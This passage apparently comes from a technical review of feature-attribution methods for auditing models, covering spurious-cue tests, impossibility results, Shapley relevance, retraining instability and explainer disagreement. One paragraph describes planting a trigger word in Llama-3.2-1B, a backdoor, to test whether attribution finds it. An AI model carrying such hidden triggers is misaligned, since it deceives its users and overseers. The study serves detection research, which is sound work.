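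## Whether trained models behave as badly as the theorem allows

For any test based on complete and linear attributions, a rich class of models contains at least one on which the test fails. But an auditor examines a single model, which a developer fitted to data rather than chose as a counterexample. If training tends to produce models that behave much the same far from an applicant as nearby, attributions could be reliable in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this possibility open, and they tested it on trained networks in the same 2022 paper.

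### Eight datasets, ten networks each

The five tabular datasets cover wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone (a shellfish). The three image datasets contain handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks to similar accuracy from different random seeds and drew 20 test cases.

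They found the right answers by running the networks on altered copies of each case. For each feature, they made 20 copies in which only that feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, the right answer is "increase" if the network's average output is higher over the upper half of these values than over the lower half. In the spurious-feature task, the network counts as sensitive to a feature if its output varies more than it does for 80% of features in a comparison sample.

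They then tried to recover these answers from the attributions, answering "increase" if the attribution exceeded a threshold and "sensitive" if its absolute value did. They plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds to get a ROC curve. Random guessing falls on the plot's diagonal, where sensitivity and specificity sum to 1. The experiment addresses the objection because these rates are averages over test cases, whereas the theorem's rates are guarantees for the worst model.

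SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing. The results were similar for changes from 1% to 50% of a feature's range. The paper shows these results as curves without summary figures, so these comparisons are judgements by eye.

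### The sign rule fails on straight lines too

Some of this failure occurs even in a linear model, which has no odd behaviour far from the input. When an applicant's income is below average, income's attribution has the opposite sign from its weight. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, a positive attribution is equally likely whether the weight is 2 or −2, so the ROC curve for recourse is exactly the diagonal. Dividing each attribution by the applicant's income minus the average would correct this, but the experiment used the raw attribution because published applications of SHAP and Integrated Gradients do so.

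The recourse results therefore show that the usual rule fails on ordinary networks, but they don't show that training produces anything like the theorem's counterexamples. The same arithmetic may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the average slope along the path.

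The spurious-feature task is better evidence against the objection. In a linear model, features with large weights tend to get large attributions. If the trained networks had been close to linear, SHAP should have beaten guessing at this task, but it mostly didn't.

I would put less weight on the image results.

Each pixel was a separate feature, but an auditor would want to know about all the pixels in a watermark together. Integrated Gradients also gives exactly zero to any black pixel when the baseline is a black image, regardless of how brightening that pixel would affect the output, and most of a handwritten digit image is black. The gradient's failure to do better than guessing is more surprising, since it should predict the effect of a small change to one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that image models are less simple than tabular ones. Rounding error may also have hidden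 very small effects, as it did when they tried changes of less than 1%.

The networks were small even for 2022, and the paper tested only one definition of each task. The experiment shows that training alone does not make attributions safe to read in the usual way. It does not show how attributions perform on larger models or on a cue that covers a whole region of an image.

### Planted cues

Researchers have studied such cues by planting them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct attribution for real images "fundamentally ill-defined", because a network may recognise a bird by its background. Asking people to mark the evidence does not solve this, since their marks show what a person would rely on. Sarpong and Commey point out that planting a shortcut and verifying that the model uses it provides a known correct attribution.

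In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. They compared its attributions with a map that gave all the credit to the background, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the gradient 0.62, LIME 0.59 and SHAP 0.58, so all four attributed the network's predictions at least partly to the background.

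However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a network trained on the same images could also do well on the animals alone. A correct attribution might therefore assign some importance to the animal. To rule this out, they assigned labels at random and then added a cue, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images in one class. Only the cue then predicts the label, so any network with high accuracy must be using it.

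Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and nearly all of their attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image. Its success depended heavily on the type of cue. Methods often detected a watermark that was present but missed its role when the network responded to its absence. None reliably found the less visible cues, which an auditor is also least likely to notice without help.

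### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class, and as clean if adding any cue moved fewer than 10% into any class.

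When the network relied on a tag in the X-rays, attributions for tagged X-rays highlighted the tag. Attributions for untagged X-rays gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, so an auditor who looked only at those would miss the problem. When the network relied on a blurred background, the methods had trouble revealing it even if the researchers knew about it.

They also highlighted tags that the network ignored. On the X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for similarity to a map of the tag when the network relied on the tag, and 0.46 when it did not. In a parallel test on photographs of dogs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so an auditor could hardly have told the faulty network from the clean one by how strongly the tag stood out.

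Both studies also asked people to judge the models. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The network that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 when participants saw gradient attributions and 3 when they saw Integrated Gradients attributions. Most participants noticed that the attributions highlighted something unexpected, but they did not reject this network as firmly as other faulty ones.

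The 2022 study had 200 participants, only some of whom were warned about possible spurious cues. Among unwarned participants, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the faulty one, compared with 4 for both when participants saw only predictions. The 3 for the faulty model is a small improvement, but not a rejection. The medians with SmoothGrad were the same among warned participants.

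### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the 2022 study, reports the most favourable result for attributions. It first criticises the study's similarity score. On simple images of shapes, heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965 against the correct map, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. The score can therefore make a useless method look good, although Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for their own random images.

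Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their Integrated Gradients heatmaps, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it did almost as well on images that did not contain the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, even though a person could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

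This is strong evidence that training does not produce arbitrary models, because no classifier could separate networks with and without the flaw if their heatmaps had the same distribution. The result does not contradict the theorem, because 200 networks from one training recipe are a far narrower class than the theorem requires. But the classifier was trained on many examples of the flaw it had to detect. An auditor using this method would need to suspect a particular flaw and train comparison networks with and without it, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for a flaw nobody has thought of.

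*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also pools evidence that a viewer would miss in single images. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution across a dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. Auditors don't have to describe the cue in advance, but they still need other models for comparison.

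### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks show more clearly how the accuracy of attribution methods depends on what the model computes. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built some networks by hand so that they knew exactly how those networks worked. Every method was almost perfectly accurate when a network computed a weighted sum, but most methods produced errors when one feature could cancel another.

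They also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background did not predict the shape, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network and 68% for a vision transformer, a newer design that can relate any part of an image to any other. When the background did predict the shape, the convolutional network's figure fell to 53%. A fall is correct, because the network could now use the background.

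Results were much worse for a language model. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The simplest method, which removes parts of the prompt one at a time and records the change in output, put all of its attribution on the trigger. Estimating Shapley values by sampling put 67% there, LIME 37% and Integrated Gradients 4%. KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, put only 14% there, so part of the problem may be poor estimation. In a second version of the model, which kept more of its general ability but responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

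*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested networks on synthetic tabular data with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the label. The table below gives the share of attribution that went to the irrelevant features.

| Rule behind the labels | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Even spread over all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
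| Interactions between features | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

All three methods beat an even spread, but they got worse as the rule became less linear. These shares may overstate the errors, because Katakam derived the right answers from the rule that generated the data rather than from the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted noisy training labels perfectly, so they may actually have learned to use irrelevant features.

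An auditor has to distinguish these two standards. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises common methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, for giving credit to variables that have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, a second measures only the noise, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the signal, but changing it changes the output. Giving it credit would mislead a scientist asking what predicts the signal, but it is correct for an auditor checking what the model uses.

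### Behaviour on impossible inputs

The theorem's counterexamples work because a model's behaviour far from the case being explained affects that case's attribution. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect in trained models that detect network attacks. The inputs to these models must obey rules. For instance, the largest packet in a connection cannot be smaller than the average packet. LIME's altered copies of an input can break these rules, and the attribution then depends partly on how the detector handles traffic that cannot exist.

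El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with a version that repairs the altered copies, using three types of model on four datasets. They replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured how well the attributions correlated with the change in output. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks. The new version also sampled its copies differently, so the impossible inputs may not account for the whole change. On the neural networks, a similar correction hardly changed the average correlation for SHAP, from 0.63 to 0.62, but lowered it for Integrated Gradients from 0.57 to 0.43. How much this behaviour matters in practice therefore varies by method, and an auditor cannot assume that it is negligible.

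### How much weight the worst case carries

Trained models do not behave as badly as the theorem allows. Attributions often reflect heavy reliance on a visible cue, and they contain information about flaws that people cannot see. But these successes came when the model was close to linear, or when the researchers already knew the cue or had many comparison networks. An auditor who cannot assume a simple model and lacks this extra information should not treat a SHAP or Integrated Gradients value as evidence of how the output would respond to a change.

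Such an auditor may gain more confidence from the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend, in which developers first apply the method to models that are certain to use a known feature. If the method gives the right verdict on all 30 independently trained test models, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of models produced in the same way. This replaces the worst case with a measured error rate, but only for that kind of model and flaw.

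Attributions can differ even between models trained the same way. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions from accurate networks trained with different random seeds. Test models are also usually simpler than the model under audit. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic tests, concedes that its settings may look primitive compared with real networks. A method that passes such a test may therefore still fail on a larger model, though failing the test does reveal a real weakness.

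The worst case matters most when an auditor wants to clear a model. If an attribution wrongly suggests that a network uses a hospital tag, removing the tag and running the network again will expose the mistake. But if it wrongly suggests that the network ignores the tag, the auditor may never run that test.

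## Other desirable properties that cannot be had together

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers complete and linear methods, but an auditor who switches to another kind of score may still face conflicts between desirable properties. For example, people also want similar advice for similar applicants, or a ranking that stays the same when the developer retrains the model. Some of these properties conflict, and some conflicts should worry an auditor more than others.

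### Recourse advice that never jumps

A rejected applicant might read attributions as advice to raise the features with positive numbers and lower those with negative ones. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, such advice cannot both help every applicant who could be helped and change gradually from one applicant to the next.

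Their definition of helpful advice is lenient. A person with features x can move at most a distance δ, perhaps with further limits, such as being unable to change their age. T(x) is the set of points within reach that would give this person what they want, for example an approval or a score ten points higher. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0

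The attributions only have to point towards one helpful change, and their size doesn't matter. If no achievable change would help, the attributions can take any values.

The other property is robustness, which here means that φ is continuous, so the attributions never jump as x changes. Researchers often ask for robustness because they think nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical advice.

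The conflict arises when a model accepts inputs at both ends of a scale but not in the middle. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of an automated check that accepts a portrait photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In a one-feature version, x is the background's brightness minus the person's, and the check accepts when x² ≥ 1, so the background can be either much darker or much lighter than the person. The user can change x by up to 1.5.

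From x = −0.75, the user can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution has to be negative. From x = 0.75, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so it has to be positive. A continuous function that is negative at −0.75 and positive at 0.75 must be zero somewhere in between. The check rejects every photo in that range, but the user could fix any of them, because at least one of −1 and 1 is always within reach. Where the attribution is zero, it doesn't show the user which direction to move.

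The conflict depends on δ, how far the user can move. If δ is below 1, nobody can fix a photo at x = 0, so the attribution can pass through zero there without failing anyone. If δ is 2 or more, darkening the background works for every rejected photo, so a constant negative attribution works. If δ is at least 1 but less than 2, no continuous attribution works.

The general theorem of Fokkema and colleagues shows that for any nontrivial goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Even someone who knows that model perfectly and designs a method just for it will fail. In the result for complete and linear methods, by contrast, the difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know the model.

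Existing methods fail in this way. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction from there would raise the output. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at x = 2 who wants a lower output and can move by 1 would follow the negative sign down to x = 1, raising the output from about 0.02 to 0.37. On one rejected portrait, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one variant of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these attributions would help the user, because changing all pixels by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

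One option is to give up continuity. A counterfactual explanation, which reports the nearest input that gets the desired decision, always provides recourse when recourse exists. In the photo example, the recommended change is to darken the background by 0.99 at x = −0.01 and to lighten it by 0.99 at x = 0.01. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over continuity if one has to choose. They point out that the explanation jumps only where two nearest solutions are equally far away, and that such points have measure zero for a simple accept-or-reject decision. But everyone near such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

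The conflict does not arise when people can change any feature and the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves the set. The nearest accepted input then varies continuously with x. Linear models have convex accepted sets, but the photo check does not, because the line from −1 to 1 passes through rejected photos.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of attributions instead of one. With δ = 1.5, users below −0.5 would see "darker", users above 0.5 would see "lighter", and those in between would see both. The set still changes at ±0.5, but users close to each other always share at least one option. They offer this as a preliminary idea and note that robustness is easier to satisfy under definitions of continuity for sets.

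An auditor who scores explainers by their stability under small input changes could therefore mark down correct advice. On a model like the photo check, correct advice may have to jump between similar inputs, and a smooth attribution will give someone advice that doesn't work. A safer test is to make the recommended change, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The auditor should also check whether the explanation lists every option, since a lender that reports only one route to approval may leave out the one the applicant could take.

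### Accuracy in one neighbourhood

An explanation can also be accurate for small changes to an input and badly wrong for larger ones. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the complicated model f near an input x. Given a class G of simple models and a neighbourhood Z of x, the explanation is

g* = the g in G with the smallest average error against f over inputs drawn from Z

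They show that eight popular methods fit this description when G is the set of linear functions. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and in whether the error compares outputs or slopes. The gradient uses a set of points that shrinks towards x. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual value. LIME and KernelSHAP both set some features to zero, but they weight the resulting inputs differently.

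Their "no free lunch" theorem defines d as the smallest worst-case error that any g in G can achieve over all inputs. However accurate g* is in its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The proof uses the straight line from x to the input where g* has its worst error as the new neighbourhood. The worst error on this line is therefore the worst error of g* anywhere, which is at least d because no member of G has a worst error below d.

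In the photo check, for example, the score is x², and x might range from −2 to 2. The best straight-line approximation over the whole range is the constant 2, which is off by 2 at worst, so d = 2. At x = 0.5, the gradient gives the line z − 0.25, which is off by at most 0.01 for photos within 0.1 of this one. But at z = −2, the line predicts −2.25 when the true score is 4, an error of 6.25. At z = −1, it predicts −1.25, well below the cut-off of 1, although the check would accept the photo.

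This theorem does not show that an explanation accurate within 0.1 of x fails within 0.2 of x, because it sets no limit on how far the second neighbourhood extends. (In the example, the error within 0.2 is still only 0.04.) It also rules nothing out when f belongs to G, because d is then zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

Han and colleagues use this exception to test explainers, requiring a method to return f's weights when f is itself linear. With continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they fail unless modified. A method can pass this test and still give a wrong prediction, as the gradient did at z = −1.

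When f lies outside G, the remedy is to specify the neighbourhood first and then fit the explanation to it. Han and colleagues showed how much this choice matters using a network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics. They explained its predictions for 100 test cases, then altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

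A developer could therefore make either group of explainers look better by choosing the test. If a developer reports that an explainer passed a faithfulness test, the auditor needs to know how the test changed the inputs. A test that sets features to zero gives little evidence of how faithful the explainer is for a 5% pay rise. The auditor should fix the range of changes, the δ of the earlier sections, before choosing an explainer or accepting a test of one.

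### Credit for an irrelevant feature

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover yes-or-no features, such as the eligibility criteria in the cancer trial study. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values for such features with a definition of relevance from logic.

For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

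*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) contains a formula with four features. The formula could describe an office that sends a reminder (output 1) when an application arrived online and exactly one of three required documents is missing. An online application with all three documents gets no reminder (output 0). The three documents together guarantee this result, however the application arrived. No set of features that leaves out a document guarantees it, because that document could be the missing one. The documents are therefore relevant to the result, and online filing is irrelevant.

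This calculation of the Shapley value of online filing uses a baseline in which all 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely. The features take their actual values one at a time in random order, so online filing is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. The table shows how much the average output rises when online filing takes its actual value in each of these positions.

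| Documents already known to be present | Average output before filing is known | Average output once filing is known to be online | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the four changes is 11/64, or about 0.17. By completeness, all four Shapley values sum to 0 − 3/16, so the three documents share −23/64, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value, so an auditor who ranked features by size would put it first.

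Such cases also occur in larger models. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some function gives its largest Shapley value to an irrelevant feature. In the *Inadequacy* paper, they checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features and found that for 62% of them, Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. The share of individual inputs with this problem is much lower, at most about 10%. For decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 59%.

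They also found that the standard SHAP software's estimates ranked features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for fewer than 4% of the 3,200 inputs tested. An auditor who relies on the software's ranking may therefore be wrong about the Shapley values as well as about relevance.

As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva propose listing all the minimal sufficient sets and scoring each feature by how often it appears, with more weight for smaller sets. In the reminder example there is only one such set, so the documents get equal scores and online filing gets zero. However, the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them all can take a very long time. Redefining Shapley values to respect relevance would not avoid this problem in general. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, for one class of Boolean circuits, no such redefinition could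 be fast to compute unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

One can object that "relevant" could be defined differently, and that the Shapley value correctly measures something else. In this baseline, online applications get reminders 3/8 of the time, compared with an average of 3/16. Someone who wants to know how online filing affects the chance of a reminder before anyone has looked at the documents would want this difference to count.

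Changing a relevant feature does not always change the decision, either. In the earlier lending model, where either a guarantor or collateral is enough, both are relevant for an applicant who has both, because each is a minimal sufficient set by itself. Yet losing only the guarantor would not change the decision. The definition also requires the decision to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real applicant has, so the model's behaviour on those combinations can make a feature relevant.

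Irrelevance is more useful to an auditor. If changing only one feature would change the decision, every sufficient set includes that feature, which makes it relevant. A proof that sex is irrelevant for an applicant therefore shows that changing only the entry for sex would not change the decision. A Shapley value, whether low or high, does not settle this. For a single yes-or-no feature, though, the auditor can get the same answer by changing the entry and running the model once more.

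### Rankings that change with retraining

The results so far concern a fixed model, but developers retrain their models, and retraining with a new random seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but uses its features differently. Caraker and colleagues ask whether one ranking of features can hold for all such models. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a test set, rather than by their contribution to a single prediction.

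Ideally, a feature ranking would be faithful, meaning that it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance. It would also be stable, meaning that it stays the same whenever the model is retrained, and it would order every pair of features.

The core argument needs only two models that disagree. Suppose income matters more than debt in one model and less than debt in the other. A ranking that decides every pair has to put either income or debt first. If the ranking is stable, the order is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

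The argument is simply that one fixed order cannot match two different orders, and Caraker and colleagues call their proof deliberately simple. It does not depend on SHAP, correlation or the type of model. The important question for an audit is how often equally good models rank features in opposite orders.

Correlation makes such reversals likely. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces another model with the same expected accuracy and the two importances exchanged. If training favours neither feature and never gives them exactly equal importance, each ranks higher half the time. The paper's claim that ranking correlated features is a "coin flip" is based on this symmetry, which real features rarely have.

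In breast cancer data, for example, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2%. Correlated features therefore swap often only if they are also about equally useful to the model.

### Results that need extra assumptions

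Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly a single model can divide importance among correlated features. For gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, they derive that the dominant feature in a correlated group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Unlike the core argument, the derivation depends on axioms about how the trees behave. Under one axiom, a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Others give formulas for those numbers, assuming that whichever feature the first tree selects absorbs the signal that the two features share. Caraker and colleagues checked the derivation in the proof language Lean, so the ratio follows from the axioms, but measurements are needed to determine whether real trees satisfy them.

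At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratios of split counts ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. The paper therefore describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

Its results on unequal features are also hard to use. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two features' true effects, one of its tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. An auditor should not rely on these figures to decide whether it is safe to rank a particular pair of features.

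The broadest evidence is a survey by Caraker and colleagues, which found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They estimate the survey's statistical power at only 32% for its 10% threshold, so the true share may be higher. But their usual procedure changes the test data along with the random seed, which can make rankings look less stable than the models are. Under this procedure, 162 of 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data were unstable (with a flip rate above 10%). The number fell to 102 when they fixed the training and test data and changed only the seed.

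The 68% is also a share of datasets, not of feature pairs. Most pairs in the breast cancer data were stable under either procedure, so an auditor may still be able to make many useful comparisons in an unstable dataset.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie where the averages do not clearly differ. This gives up the requirement to rank every pair of features. In synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

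Averaging can take far more models when two features are nearly equal. For the two measures of tumour size, the flip rate was 45% both with one model and with averages of 10, and 30% with averages of 25. It was zero with averages of 50, but the study had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. The paper's formula suggests that this pair needs averages of about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%.

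In theory, two interchangeable features tie if and only if each dominates in the same number of models. In practice, Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as tied if a significance test detects no difference between them. With only five models, the test can easily miss a real difference, so such a tie does not show that the features are equally important.

The larger problem is that the average may not describe the model that makes the decisions. Suppose a lender's training procedure produces two kinds of model equally often. One uses only income and the other uses only the debt-to-income ratio, and they are equally accurate because the two features usually move together. The two features tie in the average, which is correct for the training procedure. But if the lender deploys the income-only model, the tie is wrong for that model, because an applicant who pays off a debt while earning the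 same salary will get the same score as before.

Caraker and colleagues recognise the distinction. They describe averaging as a way to explain what a class of models learns, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability. But they also recommend the average for the notices in which US lenders must give their reasons for refusing credit. They suggest calling income and debt-to-income ratio "jointly the primary risk factors". If the lender with the income-only model used this wording, it would give the applicant a stable but false reason for the refusal.

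The same distinction limits their conclusion about fairness audits. They argue that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination, where a model uses something like a postcode in place of race, is a coin flip when the proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. Auditors who each retrain the model could reach opposite conclusions, but those who examine the same deployed model with the same data and baseline will get the same SHAP values, apart from sampling error. The deployed model's reliance on postcode is not excused by the possibility that training with another seed would have produced a model that relies on it less.

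Instability under retraining therefore limits how long a finding stays valid and how widely it applies. An auditor who reports that postcode ranks third should say which version of the model this applies to, and a lender that retrains every month cannot keep relying on the report. Claims about whole groups of correlated features may stay valid for longer. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, features from the same group swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models, but features from different groups did so in fewer than 2%.

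## What disagreement between explainers shows

Retraining can change a ranking of features because it changes the model, but two explainers can also give different rankings for the same model. An auditor who runs SHAP and the gradient on a rejected loan application may find that debt ranks first under SHAP and income ranks first under the gradient. In general, the auditor can't conclude from a disagreement that one explainer is wrong, or from a match that both are right, although some narrower conclusions do follow.

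### Six measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies to find out what practitioners count as disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME returns coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

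Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations match. Four compare only the k features with the largest absolute attributions. The other two compare the order of any features the user cares about.

In an invented example, two explainers score the same loan applicant's features. The first gives −0.20 for debt, −0.12 for income, −0.08 for savings, +0.03 for years at current address and +0.01 for age. The second gives −0.50 for income, −0.40 for debt, +0.10 for savings, −0.05 for age and +0.02 for years at current address. With k = 3, the measures are as follows.

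| Measure | What it reports | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
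| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order | 0.8 |

These two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Feature agreement can also be high just because k is close to the number of features. If a model has seven features and k is 5, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement is at least 0.6.

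### How often explainers disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value. They used four datasets, of which two were tabular, one was news text, and one was photographs. The first tabular dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. The second describes 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each.

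For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of six explainers had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features that one explainer ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, perhaps because its 20 features leave more room for it.

On news text, the researchers set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Two random orderings of 44 words would match at about 2% of positions, so most pairs agreed poorly, but possibly more than chance would produce.

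On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole regions of the image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may matter, but the explainers also differ between the two pairs, so this comparison can't separate their effects. LIME and KernelSHAP would probably agree better than most pairs anyway, because both hide regions of the image and fit a linear model to the results.

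### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants who saw a disagreement had to say which explanation, if either, they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of those involving it.

Their reasons fell into three main groups. In 33% of cases they considered one method inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32% they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring how faithful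 each explanation was to the model.

None of the three main reasons depends on testing the model. Intuition is an especially poor guide for an auditor, whose job includes catching models that rely on something nobody expected.

### Slopes, amounts and baselines

On tabular data, the gradient-based explainers split into two pairs. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Gradient × Input, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other. This held for logistic regression as well as for neural networks, so model complexity cannot fully explain the disagreement.

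The gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, whereas Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input multiply slopes by a distance to give amounts. In a logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to each feature's weight wᵢ, and Integrated Gradients is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's baseline value. Suppose income has a weight of 2 and debt a weight of −1, and the applicant is 0.1 above the baseline on income and 3 above it on debt. The gradient ranks income first, by 2 to 1, while Integrated Gradients ranks debt first, by 3 to 0.2. Both calculations are exact, so more computation would not remove the disagreement.

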